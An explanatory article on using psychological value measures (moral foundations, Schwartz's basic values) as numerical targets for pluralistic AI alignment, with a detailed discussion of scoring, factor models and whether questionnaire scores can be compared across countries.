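# Moral foundations and other value dimensions as targets for pluralistic AI

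## Moral foundations, basic values and pluralistic AI

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI to serve people who hold different values. One approach draws on psychology, where researchers have long described what matters to people by scoring people on a short list of dimensions, such as loyalty to one's group or concern for others' suffering. Since 2023, several groups of AI researchers have proposed using such scores to tell a language model which priorities to act on.

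A value target is a statement of the values an AI system should act on, such as a company's written list of principles. A target profile is a value target written as a list of numbers, one for each value dimension. Profiles appeal to engineers because a computer can compare them directly and because decades of survey research support the questionnaires that produce them. However, psychologists wrote those questionnaires to explain how people differ, not to instruct a machine.

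### Why one target may not suit everyone

Developers shape most chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores responses by how much people would prefer them. The developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores. One reward model usually serves all users. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that this fits the chatbot to an average preference and treats the variation between people as noise.

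Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to move home to look after an ailing father or take a job abroad. Six raters in ten prefer advice that puts family duty first, and four prefer advice that puts independence first. A single reward model trained on their choices scores the duty advice slightly higher. A chatbot trained hard to maximize that reward gives the duty answer nearly every time, even though four raters in ten preferred the other advice.

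Evidence also suggests that existing models lean in particular directions. Sorensen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models skewed male, White, American, liberal and wealthy in outlook, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls the resulting preferences the "Silicon Valley default". In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave a moral questionnaire to models from most major providers. Their answers differed from one another and from those of a nationally representative human sample, and the gap was wider for more capable models.

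Many requests, such as one for the boiling point of water, have the same answer whatever the user's values. To find out how often values do matter, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, sampled 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They found a conflict between values in 25% of the requests for personal advice. This is only one category of use, so the problem is narrower than the rhetoric sometimes suggests, but it is still large given how many people now ask chatbots personal questions. In such cases, according to *Model vs. User* (2026), there is "no unique ground truth" about which values a response should express.

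Sorensen and colleagues want customisation for each user to stay within common guardrails, and they accept that some uses call for tightly controlled behaviour.

### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three of the possible meanings of "serving people with different values", and later work has largely kept their terms. In each definition, x is a question, y is an answer and M is the model.

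Overton pluralism means showing the range of reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, political science's term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer *correct* if it can be conclusively verified or if nearly everyone, across backgrounds, would agree with it. An answer is *reasonable* if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers to x, and an Overton-pluralistic model outputs all of W(x), possibly combined in one reply. The person with the ailing father would get the case for going home, the case for leaving, and perhaps one for an arrangement in between. Somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable, and a badly drawn window produces false balance, in which a fringe view gets the same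 space as a well-supported one. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train for this form directly, so that a single small model learns to produce the range without relying on a set of community-specific models.

Steerable pluralism means that the model follows a chosen perspective. The developer fixes a set A of attributes, which may be cultures, schools of thought or particular values. Given a question x and an attribute a from A, the model must produce an answer that faithfully reflects a. If the user with the ailing father prioritizes independence, the model should weigh the choice as a person with that priority would. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a change in output when the attribute changes shows only that the model responds to the attribute, and the new output may still be a caricature.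 Sorensen and colleagues also worry that broad attributes invite stereotypes, and they note that someone must decide which attributes to forbid.

Distributional pluralism means matching a population's distribution of answers. For a reference group g, the model should give each answer as often as the members of the group do:

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

The left side is the model's probability of giving answer y, and the right side is the share of people in g who give it. If 60% of a population would advise going home, the model should give that advice in about 60% of its replies. Matching the population in this way is useful for researchers who use models to pilot surveys or simulate populations, but it works poorly for giving advice, because the reply a user receives depends on a random draw. The model also expresses harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity unless they are filtered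 out. Finally, P_H is an estimate, and for many open-ended questions no survey has produced one.

A target profile fits most naturally into the steerable form, where the list of numbers replaces a. It is less useful for the other two forms. If half of a population scores 5 on respect for authority and the other half scores 1, the average is 3, a score that nobody has. Matching such a population requires a spread of profiles, and an Overton-pluralistic answer requires the arguments that people with different profiles would find reasonable.

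### Three ways of listing values

Moral foundations theory began as an attempt to explain why moral judgement varies so much between cultures yet returns to the same themes. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) recount its history in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, describing the societies that supply most participants in psychological research.) In 2004 Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph reviewed work in evolutionary psychology, cultural psychology and anthropology and proposed five candidate intuitions on which cultures build their moralities. Jesse Graham and colleagues published a questionnaire to measure them in 2011, and in 2013 set out criteria for what counts as a foundation, including that it triggers automatic emotional evaluations and that there is evidence of innate preparedness for it.

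The five moral foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Researchers often call the first two "individualizing", because they protect individual people from harm and unfair treatment, and the other three "binding", because they hold groups together. Researchers used the theory early on to explain the American culture wars. Liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, while conservatives score higher on loyalty, authority and purity.

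Atari and colleagues later split fairness into equality, the intuition that people should get equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, the intuition that reward should follow merit or contribution. These are separate dimensions, since a person can want hard workers to earn more and also want inequality to shrink. The theory's founders have never claimed that their list of foundations is complete, and its length remains in dispute.

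The basic values of the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz cover what people want from life in general, including much that has nothing to do with morality. *Suggestions for the ESS core module from Shalom Schwartz*, his proposal to the European Social Survey, describes values as deeply rooted motivations that "guide, justify or explain attitudes, norms, opinions and actions". His 1992 theory derives them from three needs that every society faces: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with other people, and the need of groups to survive.

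Schwartz arranged ten values in a circle by how compatible they are. Self-direction (independent thought and action) sits next to stimulation (novelty and challenge), followed by hedonism (pleasure), achievement (success by social standards) and power (control over people and resources). The circle continues with security, conformity (restraining impulses that would upset others or break norms), tradition, benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to) and universalism (tolerance and protection for all people and for nature), which borders on self-direction. One action can often serve two neighbouring values, while values on opposite sides conflict. The ten values fall into four larger groups, with openness to change opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence.

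The number ten is partly a convenience. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, treats the circle as a continuum that researchers may divide into as many or as few values as they find useful. In 2012 he and his colleagues divided it into 19, splitting universalism, for instance, into tolerance, concern for others and care for nature, and adding humility and face (the protection of one's public image). For AI, the circle matters more than the number of values, because a developer cannot set the scores in a Schwartz profile independently. A target with both power and universalism at the maximum will often call for two incompatible replies.

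The third taxonomy describes societies. To explain how a population's values change as its economy develops, the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel placed countries on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional values (religion, deference, national pride) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance, participation and personal autonomy. A country's position comes from its residents' answers to the World Values Survey. Beckers, Siegers and Kuntz (2012), in *Congruence and Performance of Value Concepts in Social Research*, name this line of work and Schwartz's theory as the two dominant value concepts in the social sciences. The map is very coarse as a target for an individual user. Its two coordinates distinguish Sweden from Pakistan well enough, but they give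 a model little information about how to answer a Swede who asks about an ailing father.

### From answers to scores

The original *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) has 32 questions, each answered on a scale from 0 to 5. In the first half, respondents rate how relevant considerations such as "whether or not someone was cruel" are when they judge right and wrong. In the second half, they agree or disagree with statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue." Two of the questions are there only to catch people who are not paying attention, such as one that lists skill at maths as a moral consideration. Each foundation has six of the other 30 questions, and its score is the sum of those six answers, from 0 to 30. The average politically moderate American scored 20.2 on care, 20.5 on fairness, 16.0 on loyalty, 16.5 on authority and 12.6 on purity.

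Atari and colleagues wrote 116 candidate statements for the successor, MFQ-2, and cut them to 36 over a series of studies covering 25 populations. They dropped the "relevance" format, which had confused researchers and made the scales less consistent. Respondents now rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well), and the score for a foundation is the average of its six answers. An invented respondent, Marta, might answer as follows.

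| Foundation | Marta's six answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 5, 4, 5, 4, 5, 4 | 4.5 |
| Equality | 2, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2 | 2.0 |
| Proportionality | 4, 4, 5, 4, 4, 3 | 4.0 |
| Loyalty | 3, 2, 4, 4, 3, 2 | 3.0 |
| Authority | 4, 3, 4, 4, 3, 3 | 3.5 |
| Purity | 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1.5 |

Marta's profile is v = (4.5, 2.0, 4.0, 3.0, 3.5, 1.5), which already leaves out much of the detail in her answers. Her 3.0 on loyalty combines a 4 for the duty to defend one's country with a 2 for the idea that a sports team's strength comes from loyalty. Another respondent could reach 3.0 with those two answers reversed.

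Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire measures values less directly. Respondents read short descriptions of people, such as "It is important to her to have a good time", and rate how similar each person is to themselves. Schwartz reasons that people can recognise their own values in a comparison even if they have never put them into words. The longest version has 57 descriptions, three for each of the 19 refined values. The European Social Survey has used a version with 21. According to GESIS, the German social science institute that documents the scale, 1 stands for "very much like me" and 6 for "not like me at all", so analysts must reverse the ratings if they want higher numbers to indicate more important values.

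After averaging the ratings for each value, researchers usually subtract the person's average across all values. The table shows this calculation for Marta, with ratings already reversed where necessary.

| Value | Average rating | Centred score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 5.0 | +1.0 |
| Stimulation | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Hedonism | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Achievement | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Power | 2.5 | −1.5 |
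| Security | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| Conformity | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Tradition | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Benevolence | 5.5 | +1.5 |
| Universalism | 5.0 | +1.0 |

Centring corrects for differences in how people use the rating scale. Suppose Marta's brother has the same priorities as she does but rates every value one point lower because he rarely gives high marks. His raw score for benevolence, his top priority, is 4.5, the same as Marta's score for security, which is only her fourth. After centring, their profiles are identical. Schwartz also has a theoretical reason for centring. In his view, behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so a value's importance relative to the others predicts behaviour.

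Centred scores always add up to zero, so they show a person's priorities but not how strongly that person holds values overall. Someone strongly committed to every value and someone lukewarm about all of them can end up with the same scores. Standard MFQ-2 scores keep the overall level, but they also keep any habit of choosing high or low ratings. Part of the difference between two people's moral foundations profiles may therefore reflect only how they use the five-point scale.

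### The factor model behind the scores

Averaging six answers makes sense only if the six have something in common. Psychologists express that assumption with a factor model. A factor is an unobserved trait that they infer from answers that vary together, and for each question the model reads:

answer = intercept + loading × factor + error

The *factor* is the person's level on the trait, where zero is usually the average of the group under study. The *intercept* is the expected answer from someone whose factor score is zero. It differs between questions because some statements are easier to endorse than others. Almost everybody agrees that caring for people who are suffering is a virtue, for example, but far fewer admire people who keep their virginity until marriage. The *loading* is how strongly the answer depends on the factor. The *error* is everything else that affected the answer,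 such as an unusual reading of the wording, a passing mood, or an opinion specific to that question.

In a made-up example, a care question has an intercept of 3.6 and a loading of 0.8, and Marta is one unit above average on care. The model predicts an answer of 3.6 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.4. If she ticks 5, the remaining 0.6 is error. If the loading were 0.1, the prediction would hardly change with her level of care, and her answer would provide almost no information about it. Atari and colleagues dropped three candidate care questions because their loadings were below 0.4. The remaining questions still have different loadings, but a simple average weights them equally.

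Inferring traits from answers requires two assumptions. The first is that intercepts and loadings are the same for everyone being compared, which becomes doubtful when respondents come from different countries. The second is that errors are small or cancel out, which is often untrue for a single person. Schwartz reports an average reliability (a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the answers within a scale agree) of 0.57 for the ten values in the 21-question version and 0.77 in the 57-question version. If people's scores on a value have a standard deviation of one point, a reliability of 0.57 implies a typical error of √(1 − 0.57), or about 0.66 points. With errors of that size, Marta's half-point preference for benevolence over universalism could easily be noise, but her three-point preference for benevolence over power could not. Researchers who average over thousands of respondents can tolerate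 such errors, but a chatbot that tailors its advice to Marta has only her answers to use.

### The profile as a target

The proposal to be tested against the evidence is that a model is well aligned to the extent that the distance between two profiles, v and m, is small. The profile v = (v₁, …, v_k) describes the values of a person, group or population, with one number for each of k dimensions. The profile m = (m₁, …, m_k) contains the scores for the model's behaviour on the same dimensions.

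Several people arrived at parts of this separately. The philosopher Martin Peterson applied geometry to the ethics of technology in a 2017 book, and in 2019 he extended the method to aligning autonomous systems with human values. Lokhorst (2018), in *Martin Peterson*, explains that Peterson uses five principles (cost–benefit, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness) and divides a space into Voronoi regions, each containing the locations nearest to one fixed point. The fixed points are paradigm cases, each a clear instance of one principle, and a new case falls under the principle whose paradigm it most resembles. Peterson considered it an advantage that nobody has to write a utility function (a formula that scores every outcome) in advance. The points in his space are situations, whereas those in the later proposals are people and models, but both use distance to make moral comparisons.

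Yi, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models*, brought in the psychological dimensions. They regarded Schwartz's values and the moral foundations as a possible "basis" for the space of ethical norms, in the sense in which a few axes span a geometric space. They chose the foundations for their own tests because, by their count, only five of Schwartz's values concern ethics. Their criterion for alignment compares the model's text y with text y* that a human wrote:

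average of Σᵢ |P(vᵢ | y*) − P(vᵢ | y)| < ε

Here P(vᵢ | y) is the probability that a text satisfies value i, and ε is a small tolerance. The model passes if its text satisfies each value about as much as the human text does, summed over the values and averaged over many prompts. The formula does not specify which human wrote y*, and Yi and colleagues did not need it to, since they were looking for a universal framework.

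In the same year, some of the same researchers built a version based on Schwartz's ten basic values. Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Value FULCRA*, treated each value as a dimension and labelled about 5,000 model responses on it, with −1 if the response opposed the value, +1 if it supported it and 0 if there was no clear connection. GPT-4 did most of the labelling, and three people with master's degrees in psychology settled the cases where its repeated attempts disagreed. Yao and colleagues then proposed placing a target in the same space and aligning a model by minimising the distance between its responses and the target.

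Later work has refined the idea but kept its outline. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) uses both Schwartz's values and the moral foundations as "canonical coordinate systems" and sets a target intensity for each value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's version is among the most literal, because it uses 19 centred scores from a person's own questionnaire. They match each reply to only two of the 19 values, chosen for being both relevant to the question and important to the user.

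A numerical value target is pluralistic only if it changes with the person or group that the system serves. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a target that assigns each Schwartz value a number between −1 and 1. It reports that a version distilled from roughly 16,000 human preference comparisons was close to one that researchers had set by rule of thumb. Both versions apply a single target to all users, so they are open to the same objection as an averaged reward model.

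Scoring the model on "the same dimensions" is also difficult because the two kinds of score measure different things. Marta's 4.5 on care is an average of her descriptions of herself, while a +1 in the data of Yao and colleagues is a reader's judgment of one piece of text. Although the dimensions have the same names, someone still has to decide how supportive of care a reply must be to count as a 4.5.

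Someone also has to choose how to measure distance. One common measure adds up the absolute gaps, and *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) uses a normalised form of it to compare the values a model states with those its dialogue expresses. Another, the ordinary straight-line distance, squares the gaps first. Suppose two models could be given MFQ-2 scores on Marta's scale. Model A matches her exactly on care and purity, misses by 1 on proportionality and loyalty and by 1.5 on authority, and scores 2 points too high on equality. Model B misses by 0.5 on purity and by 1 on everything else. The absolute gaps add up to 5.5 for both, so the models tie on the first measure. On the second, B is closer, at about 2.3 against 2.9. If most of Marta's questions are about looking after relatives, she would probably be better off with A, but neither measure would reflect this unless someone gave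 care a larger weight.

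## Whether questionnaire scores can be compared across countries

Comparing two profiles by distance assumes that a given score means the same thing in both. This assumption is fairly harmless when a chatbot uses one person's answers only to serve that person. It matters much more when a developer wants one profile for Japan and another for Kenya, because the two publics answered in different languages and may have different survey habits. Their scores would be comparable if the questionnaire had measurement invariance, meaning that it related to the trait in the same way in every group.

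### A gap that does not exist

The basic factor model gives each question one intercept and one loading for everybody. To allow for differences between countries, give each country g its own pair:

answer = intercept_g + loading_g × factor + error

Suppose that countries A and B care equally about purity, so that the average factor score is zero in both. One purity question has a loading of 0.8 in both countries, but its intercept is 2.8 in A and 3.3 in B, perhaps because B's translators chose a milder word. The average answer will be 2.8 in A and 3.3 in B. A researcher who assumes that the intercept is 2.8 everywhere has to explain the extra half point by the trait itself, and concludes that B is higher on purity by

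0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 units.

No such gap exists, but a developer who fitted a target profile to each public would still build two different chatbots, and the one for B might give warier advice about living together before marriage.

The same shift can hide a real difference. If B's true level on purity were 0.625 units lower than A's, its average answer would be 3.3 − 0.8 × 0.625 = 2.8, the same as A's.

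The size of the error depends on how many questions shift. If only one of six purity questions has the higher intercept, the average of the six rises by 0.5 / 6, or about 0.08, and the false gap shrinks to about 0.10 units. If all six shift together, the false gap stays at 0.625, no matter how many similar questions the researcher adds. This could happen if people in one country were more willing to agree with any statement that sounds pious. Centring the scores, as with Schwartz's values, would remove a shift that raised every score equally, but not one that raised purity alone.

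Loadings can differ too. If the loading is 0.8 in country A and 0.4 in country B, someone one unit above the national average on purity will answer 0.8 points above the average answer there in A, but only 0.4 points above it in B. People in B will look more alike than they are. Any link between purity and other variables, such as voting, will also tend to look weaker in B because the answers carry less information about the trait.

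### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

Psychologists distinguish three main levels of invariance, each of which adds a condition to the one before.

Configural invariance requires only that the same questions belong to the same factors in every country; loadings and intercepts may differ between countries. At this level, a researcher can say that people in two countries both have something like a purity factor, but cannot compare any numbers between the countries.

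Metric invariance requires each question to have the same factor loading in every country. A one-unit increase in the factor then changes the expected answer to a given question by the same amount everywhere. This lets researchers compare relationships across countries, such as whether purity predicts opposition to abortion more strongly in one country than in another.

Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, and it allows researchers to compare averages. The purity question in the example meets the metric condition but not the scalar one, so the difference between 2.8 and 3.3 is misleading. Some researchers also test for full or "strict" invariance, in which the errors also have equal variance, but comparing averages does not require it. Others settle for partial invariance, where a few questions with equal loadings and intercepts anchor the comparison and the rest may vary.

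The traditional test is multigroup confirmatory factor analysis. The researcher specifies which questions belong to which factor and fits that model to all the countries at once, first with separate loadings and intercepts, then with equal loadings, then with equal intercepts too. Each restriction makes the fit a little worse, but if the fit gets much worse, the restriction is probably false.

Researchers usually describe the fit with three statistics. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how far the model improves on one in which no question is related to any other, with 1 as a perfect score. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit while penalising complicated models. The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) is roughly the typical gap between the correlations in the data and those the model predicts. Conventional standards are a CFI above 0.95, an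 RMSEA below 0.06 and an SRMR below 0.08. When comparing one level with the next, many researchers accept a drop in CFI of up to 0.01.

Exact equality across twenty countries is a very strict requirement, since one odd translation can violate it. Newer methods test for approximate invariance instead, and the choice of method can change the conclusion. *Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups* (Rudnev, Vauclair and colleagues, 2020) tested a short scale of belief in good and evil as real forces. Exact tests gave marginal support for partial metric invariance, which is not enough to justify comparing averages, while an approximate method supported partial scalar invariance, which is enough.

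These tests can only detect questions that behave differently from the others on the same factor. If all six purity questions have a loading of 0.8 and an intercept half a point higher in B, the answers look exactly as they would if B really were 0.625 units higher on purity. Analysing the purity answers alone cannot show which explanation is correct. Passing the tests therefore does not guarantee that the scores are comparable, although failing them is a reason to doubt it.

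### The original questionnaire in 27 countries and in 30

The hardest test of the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire used data from the Survey of World Views, which recruited people online through universities and colleges in 33 countries in 2012. Researchers analysed the 27 countries with at least 100 participants. The sample included 8,055 people, mostly in their early twenties, and ranged from 139 in Mexico to 411 in Morocco. Participants answered a 20-question short form, with four questions for each foundation, in an official language of their country.

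The researchers divided the countries into three mixed sets of nine so they could develop a model on one set and check it on the next. In the first set, which included the United States, Germany, Kenya and Malaysia, the standard five-factor model failed in every country. It produced correlations above 1 between factors, which is impossible. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* (2023), a study of the Dutch translations, attributes the failure to factors that were highly correlated and too numerous for the data. This means people's answers did not separate the five foundations clearly enough for the model to estimate them.

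A looser model, which let a question belong to more than one factor, did somewhat better. The researchers derived it from the pooled answers of the first nine countries, where only 10 of the 20 questions related most strongly to the foundation they were meant to measure. It ran in six of the nine countries in the second set: China, Morocco, Peru, Spain, Thailand and Ukraine. The table shows the fit in those six at each level of invariance.

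| Level imposed | CFI | RMSEA | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 0.870 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Metric | 0.819 | 0.072 | 0.131 |
| Scalar | 0.621 | 0.100 | 0.161 |
| Full | 0.492 | 0.111 | 0.215 |

The comparative fit index (CFI) falls short of the conventional standard even when the model lets loadings and intercepts differ between countries. Requiring equal intercepts lowers it by another 0.198, about twenty times the drop usually tolerated. In the third set of countries, the model ran only in Brazil and Singapore. The researchers concluded that they had no evidence for five foundations that generalise across the world. Atari and colleagues accept that the short form cannot support meaningful comparisons between countries.

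Some features of the survey may have worsened the results. The questions came in a fixed order, which can inflate the correlations between neighbouring answers, and a few hundred people per country is a small sample for such a complicated model. People had sought out the early English-language version out of curiosity about their own morals, while these participants took part for money. But poor data cannot be the whole explanation, because two other questionnaires in the same survey, one on personality and one on general beliefs about how the world works, showed better invariance. An international team had developed the beliefs questionnaire from the outset, whereas the moral one was first developed in the United States and later used abroad.

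A second large study seems to contradict this result. Doğruyol and colleagues (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory*, also tested a short form, using data from 30 societies. They concluded that the five-factor structure is stable in both kinds of culture, although the loadings differ between them.

The two studies probably share no data. Doğruyol and colleagues probably used answers from Many Labs 2, an international project that repeated well-known psychology experiments and recruited its participants separately from the Survey of World Views. Yilmaz and Alper, who both worked on that paper, used Many Labs 2 answers in another paper the same year, *The link between intuitive thinking and social conservatism is stronger in WEIRD societies* (2019). Its data covered 7,263 people in 30 countries, with three questions per foundation and the same division into WEIRD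 and non-WEIRD countries.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "stable". Doğruyol and colleagues found the same five factors in both groups, which is configural invariance, but the loadings differed, so metric invariance failed. Comparing average scores requires scalar invariance, which in turn requires metric invariance. Neither study therefore gives a developer grounds for comparing averages, though they disagree about whether the five factors are there at all.

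Much of that remaining disagreement probably comes from how the researchers grouped people. A model tested separately in 27 countries, including Nepal, Tanzania and Canada, can fail in any one of them, and each sample has only a few hundred people. A model fitted to two large blocks can fail in only two places, and differences between countries within a block can average out. The non-WEIRD block in Many Labs 2 combines Brazil, China, India and Turkey, whose publics are unlikely to read a question about tradition in the same way. Atari and colleagues call the WEIRD/non-WEIRD dichotomy problematic and prefer to place societies on a continuum. *A Problem in Theory and More*, a re-analysis of Many Labs 2, criticises splitting countries at the mean of a WEIRD score, and its simulations show that a project of this design has very little statistical power to detect cultural influences. The 27-country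 analysis is more relevant for anyone who wants a profile of each country.

Unequal loadings also affect conclusions about how the foundations relate to other traits. Yilmaz and Alper found that people who did better on a short test of analytic thinking scored lower on the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity) in WEIRD countries, with a coefficient of −0.136. In non-WEIRD countries the coefficient was 0.006, close to zero. Culture may change how thinking style relates to morality. But if the questions carry less information about the binding foundations in non-WEIRD countries, the link would look weaker there even if it were the same everywhere. Yilmaz and Alper mention translation problems and unfamiliarity with rating scales as possible explanations.

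### Differences within a country

Scores may not be comparable even between groups that share a country and a language. PsyPost reported on a 2016 study, led by Don Davis and Kenneth Rice of Georgia State University, which found that parts of moral foundations theory did not replicate well among Black people in the United States. The first sample was 58.3% Black and 41.7% White, and the second, of 490 people, was 63.5% Black. Both showed metric but not scalar invariance between the two groups, and the five-factor model fitted poorly.

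Because metric invariance held, Davis and Rice could compare relationships between variables across the two groups. Conservatism was less strongly associated with respect for authority and purity among Black participants than among White ones, and a second, four-question measure of conservatism gave the same result. A developer who inferred purity scores from people's politics would therefore make larger mistakes about Black Americans. Scalar invariance did not hold, so the developer could not safely compare the two groups' average scores either.

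Results elsewhere are mixed. In a sample of 2,282 Swedish adults, most comparisons between men and women, age groups and religious groups passed at all three levels, but even the configural model fit poorly for people with very little education or very low incomes. When the model included questions about liberty, whether the comparison between left-wing and right-wing Swedes passed the scalar test depended on the number of factors in the model. The study of the Dutch translations found that the short form did not support comparisons between men and women, although several studies have found that the full questionnaire does.

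A national profile averages over all these groups. If the poorest respondents understand the questions differently from everyone else, the national average misrepresents them, and a larger sample will not correct the error.

### What MFQ-2 achieved

Atari and colleagues built MFQ-2 with these failures in mind. They tested their first candidate questions in India and the United States, then added Iran for the second round because the original questionnaire had given especially odd results there. In an earlier comparison of Iran and the United States, it had failed at all three levels, and the statement that some acts are wrong because they are "unnatural" had been hard to translate. For the third round they chose the United States, Ecuador and China, which are culturally far apart.

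In the main test, 3,902 people answered the 50 questions that remained after the earlier rounds. They came from 19 countries that had not been part of those rounds, with about 205 people per country, in samples designed to reflect each country's mix of ages, genders and political views. Atari and colleagues dropped 14 questions that were related to more than one foundation and kept 36. When they fitted the six-factor model to all 19 countries at once, the CFI was 0.896, the RMSEA 0.052 and the SRMR 0.070. They describe this as strong evidence of configural invariance. The RMSEA and SRMR meet the conventional standards, but the CFI falls clearly short.

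For the other two levels they used the alignment method, which does not require exact equality. It starts from the configural model, where every country has its own loadings and intercepts. It then chooses the countries' factor averages and variances to leave a few large differences between countries and many negligible ones, rather than many medium-sized ones. If countries A and B score about the same on five purity questions but B scores much higher on the sixth, alignment treats the sixth as the exception. The method's developers suggest, as a rule of thumb, accepting the result if no more than 25% of the loadings or intercepts differ noticeably.

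| Foundation | Non-invariant loadings | Non-invariant intercepts |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.0% | 5.3% |
| Equality | 0.0% | 21.9% |
| Proportionality | 0.0% | 11.4% |
| Loyalty | 0.0% | 24.6% |
| Authority | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Purity | 2.6% | 39.5% |

The loadings were almost entirely invariant, a large improvement on the original questionnaire. The intercepts met the 25% rule for every foundation except purity. Atari and colleagues conclude that scores for the other five foundations "can be reliably compared across cultural groups" and advise caution with purity. All six purity intercepts were noninvariant in Argentina, as were four of the six in Chile. The question about treating the body as a temple was the least consistent, with a noninvariant intercept in 10 countries. In the pooled data, it also loaded more strongly on authority (0.37) than on purity (0.21).

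Loyalty was only just under the 25% limit. Six questions in 19 countries give 114 intercepts for each foundation, and 28 of loyalty's (24.6%) differed, so one more would have put it over. An intercept counts as different in alignment only if the difference is statistically significant, and with about 205 people per country, many moderate differences will not reach significance. Larger samples could well push equality and loyalty past 25%.

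The alignment method estimates comparable averages for each country by adjusting for questions with odd intercepts. Standard MFQ-2 scores don't include this adjustment, so national profiles that an AI developer builds from them will still reflect those intercepts.

Most independent tests have each covered a single country. In Türkiye, the six-factor model fitted the answers of 1,099 people very well. It also held up in Britain and the United States, although loyalty there split into loyalty to country and loyalty to clan. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (2025) re-analysed MFQ-2 data from trainee teachers in Ghana and found full invariance between men and women. The CFI fell only from 0.967 to 0.959 as restrictions were added, which shows how little fit can be lost when a questionnaire works the same way for two groups. Musa, Müller and Hopp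 (2026), in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, plan to test a German version, including its invariance, on about 1,200 people. A review of personality and value measures, *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (2026), rates MFQ-2 above its predecessor, but the review's cross-country evidence comes from the 19-country study by Atari and colleagues. These studies support the six foundations as a description of people in several countries, but they do not test whether a 3.5 in one country equals a 3.5 in another.

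### Schwartz's values

Researchers have tested Schwartz's questionnaires across countries for longer than the original moral questionnaire, and with better results at the metric level. In 2008 Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Schwartz examined the 21-question version in 20 countries of the European Social Survey. They could distinguish only seven of the ten values, because they could not separate three pairs that are adjacent on Schwartz's circle: power and achievement, conformity and tradition, and benevolence and universalism. Those seven reached metric invariance, so researchers could compare how values relate to age or voting across all 20 countries. Scalar invariance failed across the full set, so they could compare averages only within smaller groups of countries.

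The later 57-question version separates the values better. Schwartz and Jan Cieciuch tested it in 2022 on more than 53,000 people in 49 cultural groups and 32 languages. Almost all the 19 values reached metric invariance, and the values fell around the circle in the order the theory predicts. Schwartz and Cieciuch recommended the questionnaire for comparing how groups rank the values and what those priorities correlate with, which is a more modest use than comparing absolute levels.

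Even the order of priorities depends partly on intercepts. If a translation makes the security questions half a point easier to endorse, security will rise above any value that was less than half a point ahead of it. In Marta's centred profile, that would put security level with self-direction and universalism. Only wide gaps in a national ranking, such as benevolence far above power, are safe from shifts of this size.

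Neither family of measures is clearly better for national profiles. Support for metric invariance comes from more countries and larger samples for Schwartz's values. The case for comparing averages across countries is stronger for MFQ-2, but it rests on one study and a lenient method.

### Whether a failed test rules out comparison

Since so many value measures fail scalar tests, some social scientists suspect the tests. Christian Welzel, one of the political scientists behind the map of world values, argued with colleagues in 2021 that failed invariance is an overstated problem. Their argument begins with the arithmetic of rating scales. On a scale from 1 to 5, answers that average m can have a variance of at most

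(m − 1) × (5 − m).

When almost everybody approves of something, their answers have little room to vary. On a 1-to-5 scale, the variance can be as high as 4 if the average answer is 3, but no higher than 0.76 if the average is 4.8. This limited variance shrinks the answers' correlations with other answers and changes the loadings, even if every respondent understands the question identically. A failed comparability test therefore doesn't prove that a question means different things in different places.

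Welzel and colleagues also questioned whether a factor model suits values. The factor model is "reflective", meaning that an underlying trait causes the answers, so the answers should vary together. An index can instead be "formative", meaning that its components define it. For example, the United Nations' Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and income, and people don't reject it if schooling and income are only loosely related in some countries. On this view, researchers should judge a value index by whether it correlates with other variables as theory predicts. National scores on the values Welzel studies, which concern freedom of choice and equal opportunity, correlate with democracy, as his theory predicts.

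Bart Meuleman and colleagues, several of them specialists in invariance testing, replied in 2022, pointing out that factor models for ordered categories already exist. These models treat each answer as a step on a hidden continuous scale, so they can allow for answers piling up at one end. They also found too little theoretical argument for treating values as formative, a choice that gives up many of the usual checks on whether a questionnaire works. Their most damaging objection is that a correlation between national value scores and democracy is good evidence for the scores only if the scores are already comparable. If people in democracies find the questions easier to endorse, the correlation will appear anyway.

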